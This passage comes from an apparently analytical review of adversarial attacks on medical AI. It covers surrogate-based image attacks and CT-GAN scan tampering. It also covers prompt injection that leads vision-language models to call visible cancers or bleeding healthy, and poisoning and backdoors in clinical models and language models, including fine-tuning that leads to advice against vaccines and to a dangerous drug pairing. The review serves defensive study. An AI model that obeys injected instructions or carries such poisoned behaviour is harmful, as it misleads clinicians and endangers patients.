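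The two black-box attackers lack the model's parameters, but one can see everything the patient enters into the phone, and the other knows how each patient's illness will turn out. Both also need the model's predictions for many candidate inputs. None of the six experiments tested an attacker who could forge readings but had none of this information.

No experiment tested whether an error changed treatment or harmed a patient. The glucose experiment comes closest, because the app may turn the forecast into a dose without anyone checking. A wrong ECG label would normally reach a doctor before anyone acted on it, and the three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as the original. The ECG attack is dangerous mainly where the label determines what happens next and nobody looks at the trace.

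## Experiments on medical images and clinical text

The experiments on signals and records varied the attacker's knowledge along with the data, the model and the goal, so their results can't show how much any one piece of knowledge helps the attacker. Images allow a cleaner test because large public collections let researchers train many similar models. They can build a target and a surrogate that differ in one respect, then measure how well attacks designed on the surrogate still work on the target.

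### What a mismatched surrogate costs the attacker

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran this test on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in microscope images. The attacks were untargeted. The attacker could alter the image but couldn't query the target or see its parameters, and so computed the change on a surrogate that could differ from the target in three ways:

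- **Architecture.** Each network was an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121, two common designs for image recognition.
- **Training data.** The researchers divided the patients at random into two halves. The surrogate learned from the same half as the target or from the other one.
- **Pre-training.** A network started from random weights or from weights learned on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Developers of medical software often choose ImageNet because it tends to improve accuracy and shorten training.

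Each result is an average over the fast gradient method and projected gradient descent, its many-step refinement. No pixel changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the range. This was the largest limit at which the changes still looked subtle to the researchers in all three kinds of image, though they didn't ask medical experts to judge.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the share of pairs, each made up of a diseased and a healthy image, in which the network gives the diseased image the higher score. As with the concordance index, guessing gives about 0.5 and a fully reversed order gives 0. Networks that started from random weights had AUCs of 0.86 for eyes, 0.75 for chests and 0.87 for lymph nodes. The attacks lowered them by these amounts:

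| How the surrogate differs from a target with a random start | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its final weights | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Other training images | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Other architecture | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Other training images and other architecture | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Pre-trained targets had AUCs of 0.94, 0.78 and 0.87, and the attacks lowered them by different amounts:

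| How the surrogate differs from a pre-trained target | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its final weights | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Other architecture | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Random start | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Other architecture and random start | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Attacks weaken most when the attacker uses a surrogate that isn't pre-trained against a pre-trained eye model, which cuts the damage from 0.94 to 0.14. For chest X-rays, mismatches in pre-training and architecture reduce the damage by similar amounts, while for lymph nodes a mismatch in architecture reduces it most. Training the surrogate on different images never has the largest effect of the three, but this mismatch was mild because both sets of images were halves of the same collection. Using images from another hospital, taken on different machines, would probably weaken the attack more.

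Two mismatches together weaken an attack by no more than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes by much less. For chest X-rays, using the wrong architecture reduces the damage from 0.27 to 0.11, and also using different training images reduces it only slightly further, to 0.10. Keeping the training images secret as well as the architecture may therefore give a developer little extra protection.

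The size of the attacker's image collection can also matter. When the surrogate was trained on half as many of these images, the damage to the eye network fell from 0.30 to 0.11, and the damage to the chest network fell from 0.19 to 0.16. The damage to the lymph-node network didn't fall, possibly because even the smaller set held more than 73,000 images.

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled each computed change among the pixels, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. At the 0.02 cap, the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage from the original changes came from their pattern, not the amount of noise.

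### Why public starting weights help the attacker

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why attacks transfer so easily between pre-trained networks. Two networks of the same architecture start with identical weights, so they may learn similar features. They may also keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. The second reason must account for at least part of the effect, because pre-training also made attacks on eye and chest images transfer more easily between networks of different architectures, which can't share starting weights.

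It also fits the differences among the three tasks. Pre-training raised the AUC by 0.08 for eyes, 0.03 for chests and not at all for lymph nodes, and it helped the attacker most for eyes and least for lymph nodes. However, three tasks are a small sample, and one later result doesn't fit. When the lymph-node target model had little training data, pre-training made it slightly less accurate but still easier to attack.

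That result comes from a test meant to represent a hospital with a small private collection of images. The target models were trained on a tenth of one half of the data, about 3,900 images for the eye model, and the surrogates on all of the other half. With random starts and matching architectures, the attacks lowered the AUC by only 0.01 for eyes and chests and 0.03 for lymph nodes. The small drop for eyes means little, because the target's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack. The lymph-node result is better evidence that a small private data set can protect a useful model, since the AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

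The pre-trained eye network reached an AUC of 0.88 on the same small collection, and the attack reduced it to 0.13. On this task, keeping the training images private did little to protect a network whose starting weights anyone could download. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers consider avoiding standard components, including pre-training, where this doesn't make the system much less accurate. Without pre-training, the eye model's AUC would fall from 0.94 to 0.86 with plenty of data and from 0.88 to 0.61 with little, so avoiding it would hardly be practical for a small hospital.

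### Two other tests of transfer

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues tested attacks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up photographs of skin moles. They used ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet for all three. Their black-box attacker trained a separate copy of the target network as a surrogate, so the two matched in every factor that Bortsova and colleagues later varied.

| Accuracy | Eye | Chest | Skin |
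|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Imperceptible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imperceptible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

On eye photographs from the same collection, Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack reduced the AUC to 0.002, and the best-matched attack in 2020 reduced it to 0.00. These results are close to the best case for a black-box attacker. In the 2020 tables, the pre-trained eye network's AUC under attack ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 depending on the surrogate, so knowing only that an attack is black-box is not enough to predict its effect.

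The chest X-ray results differ more, with an AUC under attack of 0.014 in 2018 and 0.31 in the most similar 2020 test. The 2018 network only distinguished X-rays showing a collapsed lung from normal ones, while the 2020 networks scored 14 abnormalities and a "no finding" label, so the tasks weren't equally hard to attack.

The adversarial patches are small computed pictures placed over part of the image. They are visible, but they work on any image and in many positions, so the attacker doesn't need to see the patient's image first. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a patch could also be placed on the camera lens. It would alter the image before the device recorded it, much like electromagnetic interference with an ECG, so a later check that the file hadn't changed would find nothing wrong. Patches cut from real images of the target class did much less damage, so most of the effect came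 from the computed pattern.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of networks, including vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Older convolutional networks, such as Inception and DenseNet, start from small neighbouring regions. The 3,500 combinations tested covered seven attacks, seven networks, four collections of medical images and five perturbation budgets. Black-box success rates averaged 72% to 82% between pairs of convolutional networks and 91% to 93% between pairs of transformers.

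These figures probably overstate how well the attacks transfer. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, with no further training on the medical images, and counted every wrong output after the attack as a success. One of the collections has nine tissue types, so random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time, and a network that has never learned those types should get most of the images wrong without any attack.

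This could also explain Curl and colleagues' main finding, that success has almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the change. As the budget grew 16-fold, black-box success against convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, where the networks had learned the task, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.04 reduced the eye networks' AUC from 0.56 to 0.32 under the fast gradient method. Curl and colleagues are right that a success rate should come with a measure of how visible the change is, but their data don't show that success and visibility are unrelated.

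The most transferable attack combined the gradients of all the networks in a family and reached 92.3% in the black-box setting, compared with about 81% for the others. That family appears to include the target, which would give the attacker some white-box knowledge.

Finlayson and colleagues and Curl and colleagues both found that attacks usually do less damage when they are computed on a surrogate instead of the target. Bortsova and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, but their results are consistent with this, since the damage usually shrank as the surrogate became less like the target. Bortsova and colleagues (2020) and Curl and colleagues (2026) disagree on which architecture is safest. Curl and colleagues found Inception-v3 the easiest convolutional network to fool, whereas in the 2020 study, whether Inception or DenseNet was easier to fool depended on the task and the surrogate. None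 of the three studies tested whether an attack computed on a convolutional network also fools a transformer.

### A white-box result on its own

Selvakkumar, Pal and Jadidi (2021), in *Addressing Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Smart Healthcare Perspectives*, used the fast gradient method to attack a network that sorted photographs of moles into benign and malignant. The network's accuracy on 300 test images fell from 88% to 11%, and the number of malignant moles it missed rose from 20 to 132 out of 150.

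This untargeted result is little evidence of what a weaker attacker could do, because the researchers computed every change from the network's own gradient and didn't try a surrogate model. In Finlayson and colleagues' skin test, a white-box attacker reduced accuracy to 0%, but an attacker using a nearly identical copy of the network reduced it only to 37.9%. A less similar copy might have left accuracy higher. The text of the 2021 paper also doesn't give the perturbation size, so readers can't tell whether a dermatologist would have noticed the change.

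An attack with many smaller steps might have fooled the network on the remaining images too, pushing accuracy below 11%. The experiment shows that this network is vulnerable to an attacker who has its parameters, but the size of the drop doesn't show whether it is more vulnerable than other networks or what an attacker without the parameters could do.

### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change what the image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and removed them from others. A CT scan is a three-dimensional image built from many X-ray slices, and these cancers appear in it as round lumps called nodules.

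The attack uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces fake images and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so the fakes become more convincing. To alter a scan, the program cuts out a small cube of lung, blanks its centre, fills the gap and pastes the cube back. One version learned to fill the gap with nodules at least 10 mm across. The other learned from harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. The program uses the edges of the cube to join the new tissue to the surrounding anatomy.

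Three radiologists then examined 70 altered and 30 genuine scans.

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The warning helped far more with added cancers than with removed ones, perhaps because a fake nodule gives the radiologist something to inspect, while a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking lung. These rates cover only altered scans, but a suspicious radiologist may also doubt real cancers, which would harm patients with unaltered scans. Altered scans would also be much rarer in a hospital than in the test, so staff would find it hard to stay as alert as the warned radiologists.

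A lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed all the scans that CT-GAN had altered. This failure differs from those caused by imperceptible changes. If an attacker adds faint noise to an X-ray of a collapsed lung, a radiologist can still see the collapse, and so could a better classifier. If the attacker removes a tumour from a scan, the evidence is gone, and even a perfect classifier would report a healthy lung. Like a forged oxygen reading, CT-GAN relies on false data being accepted as real rather than on a flaw in the model, so making the classifier robust to small changes would not stop it.

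The attacker needs access to the scan before anyone reads it, but needs neither knowledge of the classifier nor a surrogate of it. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues covertly intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network, where images travelled unencrypted.

Bortsova and colleagues nevertheless consider imperceptible noise the more likely threat, because convincing alterations are hard to produce and may require a lot of training data. The lung experiment weakens this argument, at least for nodules. The researchers trained its cancer-adding network on 169 real nodules, which they rotated, flipped and shifted to make 11,323 examples, and training took 26 hours on one graphics card. But each new disease would need its own examples and perhaps its own network, whereas the same noise algorithm works for any label the classifier can output.

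CT-GAN is a targeted attack in the sense that the attacker chooses the false diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues use "targeted" to mean that the attacker chooses a specific patient, and call an attack "untargeted" if the victim can be any patient.

### Instructions hidden in images and text

Vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in ordinary language. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into the input that the model treats as an instruction or a fact. Prompt injection doesn't require gradients, a surrogate model or queries. It also doesn't require access to training, unlike attacks that corrupt a medical language model during fine-tuning.

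*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on images of 18 patients with clearly visible cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, views from inside the gut and microscope slides. The injected text was an instruction to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. The text appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

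| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The reported success rate is roughly the increase in the rate of missed cancers, so it is closer to an accuracy drop than to the usual success rate. By this measure, the attack was more successful against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against the older Claude 3 Opus, even though Sonnet missed fewer cancers under attack, because Sonnet's miss rate started lower and rose by more. Even without an attack, every model missed at least one in six cancers, although the researchers had chosen obvious cases.

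Text in tiny letters or faint colours misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear text did. The two Claude models were less affected by faint text, possibly because they often failed to read it. Clusmann and colleagues also tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only the ethical instruction made a clear difference, and only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the injection success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

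*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar test on 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy. The models' tasks included detecting bleeding, finding polyps, spotting needles and sponges, and judging the surgeon's skill.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | False text in the prompt | False text briefly at the start of the video | False text throughout the video |
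|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

The two Gemini models give the most direct evidence on whether newer models are more resistant. With false text throughout the video, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and by 30 for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes output a warning that the text didn't match the video. Despite this improvement, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still wrong half the time, too often for a surgeon to rely on it. A later release date doesn't guarantee resistance either, since GPT-o4-mini-high, also a 2025 model, did about as badly as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two experiments can't show how models released since then would perform.

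A false caption denying visible bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% on ten clips, and one claiming bleeding reduced it from 90% to 67% on ten clips without any. With so few clips, small differences between models mean little. When the researchers disguised the false caption as device information, it was less effective against both Gemini models but just as effective against GPT-o4-mini-high. Surgical screens normally carry such text, so a model can't ignore all writing in the picture.

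Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before making a final decision. The false caption made these assessments worse, which the researchers take as evidence that it disrupts perception rather than only overriding the decision. The models may instead have accepted the caption first and then described the blood to match it. Asking for these assessments improved Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, so it isn't a dependable defence.

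Prompt injection removes much of the usual difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, because the attacker can name the desired diagnosis in text instead of searching for noise that produces that label. However, the experiments mostly tested simple falsehoods such as "healthy" or "no bleeding". It may be harder to get a model to justify a specific wrong diagnosis that the image contradicts.

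An attacker could insert a false statement into a clinical note, just as they could with the written prompts in these tests, because the model reads both as text. Neither experiment tested a false statement hidden in a full patient record. Other entries in such a record might contradict the statement, but a doctor would also have more text to search through.

### From pixels to vital signs

An attacker has to change each vital sign more than each pixel of an image, because a monitoring system has far fewer inputs. If every pixel of a 256-by-256 X-ray moves by 0.02 on a scale 2 units wide, or 1% of its range, the changes add up to 1,311. In a monitoring system with 15 features on the same scale, the changes would total only 30 even if every reading moved from one end of its range to the other. An image network usually gives each pixel less weight, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.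 Still, a 1% change is unlikely to be enough for an attack on vital signs. If oxygen saturation runs from 70% to 100%, 1% of the range is 0.3 points, which is too small for an ordinary oximeter to display.

A mismatch between the surrogate and the target should also weaken attacks on models that read vital signs, because transfer depends on whether the two models respond to input changes in the same direction, whatever the inputs are. The size of the effect will probably differ. The largest effect in the image experiments came from ImageNet weights, which are no use to a small model that reads heart rate and glucose. A vendor that trained such a model from scratch on private data would avoid this weakness. However, an attacker may find it easier to guess which way to change a vital sign than which way to change a pixel.

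A radiologist can still diagnose an X-ray correctly after an attacker adds imperceptible noise, but a nurse can't tell from a stored saturation of 97% that it was forged. Forged readings resemble CT-GAN's altered scans more than they resemble noise, although the attacker doesn't need a generative network to make them convincing. To check a reading, the nurse has to look at the patient or take another measurement. Repeating a measurement is easier with an oximeter than with a CT scanner, because clipping the oximeter on again takes seconds, while a second scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

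Prompt injection doesn't work against a classifier that accepts only numbers, because a glucose value can't contain written instructions. It could work if a hospital gave the readings to a language model along with device names, error messages or notes typed by the patient. An attacker who controlled one of those text fields might then change the reported condition without altering the readings.

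## Experiments that corrupt the training data

Poisoned training data can make a model misjudge many later patients, whereas a false statement in a prompt affects only the case at hand. However, the false records must first get into the training set and pass any checks the developers run. Most poisoning experiments start with the records already in place, so they measure the effect on the model but not how likely an attacker is to get the records in.

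### Who could get at the training data

Adding records takes the least access. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators who could do it during their ordinary work. It also describes a scenario in which 200 to 500 outsiders book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which the hospital's software transcribes and later uses for training. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they rate their confidence in the scenario as low and know of no precedent.

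Changing existing records or labels requires permission to edit them, and hospital record systems usually log edits. An attacker may find it easier to alter a copy the hospital exported for research, since that copy might never be compared with the patients' charts again.

Changing the model itself requires access to the training process or to the finished parameters. The attacker could work for the vendor or publish a tampered model for hospitals to download. Clinical researchers often share the parameters of language models because training is expensive, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Even careful checks of a hospital's own records do not protect it against a model that was corrupt when it arrived.

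### Damage that a test can reveal

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), by Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, appears to be the first systematic study of poisoning on medical data. The researchers attacked six machine-learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. Their attack only adds records, with one procedure for designing them and another for inserting them. Accuracy fell by as much as 24%, according to *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (2023).

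The attacker could use summary statistics instead of the training records. The attack also worked, though less well, with no access to the data at all. Summary statistics are often easy to find because medical papers routinely publish the averages and ranges of their patients' measurements.

Developers who test a model before using it are likely to notice a large loss of accuracy. When Newaz and colleagues altered 30% of their training records, their logistic regression model lost 28 percentage points of accuracy, which a test on clean records would have revealed. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues propose detecting attacks this way, by tracking several measures of accuracy and looking for deviations. This method requires clean test records. If developers split one poisoned dataset into training and test records, both sets contain false labels, and when those labels follow a consistent pattern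 that the model has learned, the test counts its wrong predictions as correct.

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* reports that attacks are harder to notice when they lower accuracy for only a small group of cases. It also reports that up to 30% of the labels in an existing dataset may be wrong by accident, so finding false labels doesn't prove that anyone planted them. Cryptography can show that a dataset hasn't changed since it left its source, but not that it was correct to begin with.

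Some medical models output a number, such as a dose of medication, instead of a label. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) studied attacks on such models in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. They applied a black-box attack to a real medical task and tested a defence on 26 datasets, concluding that the defence was effective against the attacks they considered. False doses may be harder for a reviewer to spot than false diagnoses, because two competent doctors can prescribe somewhat different amounts for the same patient.

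### A backdoor in intensive-care records

A backdoor makes a model err only when an input carries the trigger, so it avoids the general loss of accuracy. Joe and colleagues (2021) planted one in models that predict whether a patient will die, using MIMIC-III, a large public database of intensive-care records. Their trigger was a pattern in the patient data statistically close to real records. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average against a logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. The same poisoned data worked on all three, and the attacker needed no knowledge of any of them.

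A backdoor attack can succeed with little knowledge of the model because the attacker puts the weakness in the training data, where any model trained on that data can learn it. An evasion attacker, by contrast, has to find a border that the model has already learned, and that border differs from model to model. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 training records carry the trigger and the label "will survive", and that 20 genuine records happen to look similar, 10 of them from patients who died. Then 410 of the 420 records with the pattern, or 98%, are labelled "will survive". Any model that can separate these records from the rest will fit its training data better by predicting survival whenever the pattern appears.

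The attacker must know what real readings look like to design a trigger that resembles them. They must also put the trigger into the data of the patient they want misjudged, perhaps a year after planting the backdoor. A technician who can add training records but can't forge a patient's readings could plant the backdoor without being able to use it.

Checking the range of each value probably wouldn't remove the poisoned records, because the trigger looks statistically normal. Checking the labels would work better, since a hospital can compare recorded survival with death certificates. It can also look for invented patients, who have no appointments, bills or prescriptions. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients, and poisoning 5% of a database that size would take about 2,000 false records. That is a lot to enter by hand, but it would be much easier for someone who could run a script on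 an exported copy.

### False medical text on the web

Nobody curates a language model's training text record by record. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce a model that endangers patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. According to AMPLYFI's company blog post on the work, *data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and llms*, replacing 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) was enough, and such an attack would cost less than $1,000.

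An attacker may be able to get false text into this kind of dataset just by publishing it. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone whose team carried out the study, points out that language models rely heavily on unverified data. According to AMPLYFI, 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset come from vulnerable sources, such as bulk copies of web pages. Developers filter web text, but a filter that looks for spam or bad grammar would probably pass a well-written article with a false claim about a drug.

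Existing medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning. A check that compared the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts, caught over 90% of the misinformation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of misinformation caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that nearly one alarm in five was false. The check also works without finding the poisoned text among billions of words of training data.

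Carew, who reviewed the study for physicians, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), hidden instructions in documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve those documents while answering. An attacker who can place text where the tool will retrieve it doesn't have to wait for the next round of training.

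### Harmful answers in fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a general language model to medicine by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared poisoning at this stage with placing a malicious instruction in the prompt. They used summaries of 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The attacks were meant to make the model advise against the Covid-19 vaccine, recommend ibuprofen together with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or order unnecessary scans.

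In the prompt attack, the attacker controls the tool that passes the user's question to the model, and adds an instruction that the user never sees. In the fine-tuning attack, the prompt contains nothing malicious, but the model was trained on notes paired with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of test notes for which each of two models from 2024 made each recommendation.

| Model and recommendation | Normal | Malicious instruction | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
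|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: vaccine | 100.0% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4: dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4: MRI scan | 24.9% | 88.6% | 21.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

For these two models, the prompt attack did about as much damage as poisoned fine-tuning and took far less work. Newer models in the comparison weren't consistently safer. Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models, and it recommended the dangerous drug pair for 94.5% of the notes after poisoned fine-tuning, compared with 5.5% after clean fine-tuning.

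The fine-tuned models needed no trigger, so they didn't have a backdoor in the usual sense. The poisoned GPT-4 advised against the vaccine for nearly every patient, so a developer who asked it about ten patients would almost certainly notice. General medical exams are less likely to reveal the poisoning. On one set of exam questions, the GPT-4o model poisoned against the vaccine scored 78.9% and its clean counterpart 81.9%. The GPT-4o model poisoned to order scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart.

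Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from malicious ones. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure is probably the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 flagged.

Two defences were partly effective. Poisoned models tended to have larger changes in their weights, and shrinking the largest ones reduced the attack's success rate on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72% for Llama-3.3 70B, but it did less for other tasks. Rewording the input before passing it to the model reduced the fine-tuning attack's average success rate by 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3 70B. When the attacker had included reworded prompts in the training data, the reduction was only about 10 points for GPT-4o, and there was none for Llama-3.3 70B.

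Curating a hospital's own records would not protect against this attack, because Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model and then distributes it. The hospital would have to test the model on the specific decisions it will make, or accept models only from trusted sources.

### Whether 250 records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. An insider could reach 250 in a year by adding one false record per working day.

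They ran no attacks of their own, and none of the five works they cite for this claim is an experiment on hospital systems. Two, from 2018 and 2019, concern image recognition in general. Another two poisoned language models during instruction tuning or training on human feedback. The claim about dataset size comes from the fifth, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues discuss both earlier language-model studies and note that neither varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Those two studies can therefore show that a few hundred samples sufficed in one setting, but not that the same number would suffice in a much larger dataset.

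Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

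The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked just as well when their share was more than twenty times smaller. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

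Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose, and for some scans the effect levelled off only at about 75%. Part of the difference may be that they used a fixed number of notes, so raising the poisoned share also raised the number of poisoned notes, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. The trigger is probably the more important difference.

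A backdoor has to outweigh only the clean records that look as if they carry the trigger. If there are *p* poisoned records and *c* clean lookalikes, the attacker's label has a share of about

*p* / (*p* + *c*)

among the records that matter. A meaningless phrase never occurs in ordinary text, so *c* is 0 however large the dataset becomes, and only the count matters. Yang and colleagues used no trigger, so every clean answer to the same question contradicted the harmful ones. In that case *c* includes all the clean examples, and the share decides the outcome.

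Patient records probably fall between these extremes. Suppose an attacker plants 250 records with a trigger that one in 10,000 genuine records happens to resemble. In a dataset of 100,000, about 10 genuine records resemble it, so the planted records make up 96% of those with the pattern. In a dataset of 10 million, about 1,000 do, and the planted share drops to 20%. A trigger that blends in with real readings, like the one Joe and colleagues used, may therefore need more poisoned records as the dataset grows. A strange trigger needs fewer records, but a plausibility check is more likely to catch it.

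The type of model may also matter. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack works only after a language model has taken a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and each step uses only a small batch of documents. Developers often fit a logistic regression to all the records at once. Each poisoned record then counts only in proportion to its share of the total, so 250 in a million would have little influence on a model with 15 weights. Abtahi and colleagues write that an image network needs 200 to 400 poisoned images whether it learns from 10,000 or a million, but they cite the 2019 image-recognition paper for this. Joe and colleagues report their result on health records as a share of the training data.

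Even the experiments on language models did not test a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that normally follows. They also studied simple behaviours, and a backdoor that changes a drug recommendation only for patients with a certain disease might need more examples. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the result for models above 100 billion parameters. They based their estimates that poisoning would go undetected for 6 to 12 months or longer on expert judgement rather than measurement.

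### Training shared between hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server averages them, updates the shared model and sends it back for another round. A dishonest hospital can poison its own records or falsify the changes it sends.

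Averaging limits crude attacks. If 50 hospitals have equal weight, a hospital that wants to move a parameter by *d* in one round has to send a change of 50*d*, unless others push in the same direction. The server could reject anything that large, or use the median of the changes instead of the average. An attacker could instead send small changes over many rounds. Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can keep their changes within the range of the honest ones. That range is probably wide because hospitals treat different patients, and the changes from an honest specialist cancer centre might be more unusual than those from a careful attacker.

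Curating the training data is the main difficulty. In one example, one of 50 hospitals contributes 250 poisoned samples along with 20,000 genuine ones. The poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the combined data but more than 1% of that hospital's own, so the hospital is best placed to find them. If the attacker is someone at the hospital, no other participant can inspect the records, because the arrangement is meant to keep them private.

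There is little evidence on hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues analysed this scenario without testing it. Their table of results does list a simulated federation in which 250 samples gave a success rate of at least 60%, but it attributes this result to the instruction-tuning study. Souly and colleagues describe that study only as an attack on a language model called T5. It is also unclear how much protection the known defences give. Abtahi and colleagues recommend aggregation methods designed to withstand dishonest participants as the primary defence, but they also call these methods inadequate against sophisticated attacks.

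### Cleaning poisoned data from wearables

Developers can try to find and repair false records before training. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, tested this on motion data from phones and other worn sensors, which a classifier uses to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Their attacker changes labels in the training data, either at random or between similar activities. A random change may label someone who is sitting as jogging, which is easy to spot, but swapping "sitting" and "standing" is harder to detect because the sensor readings are similar.

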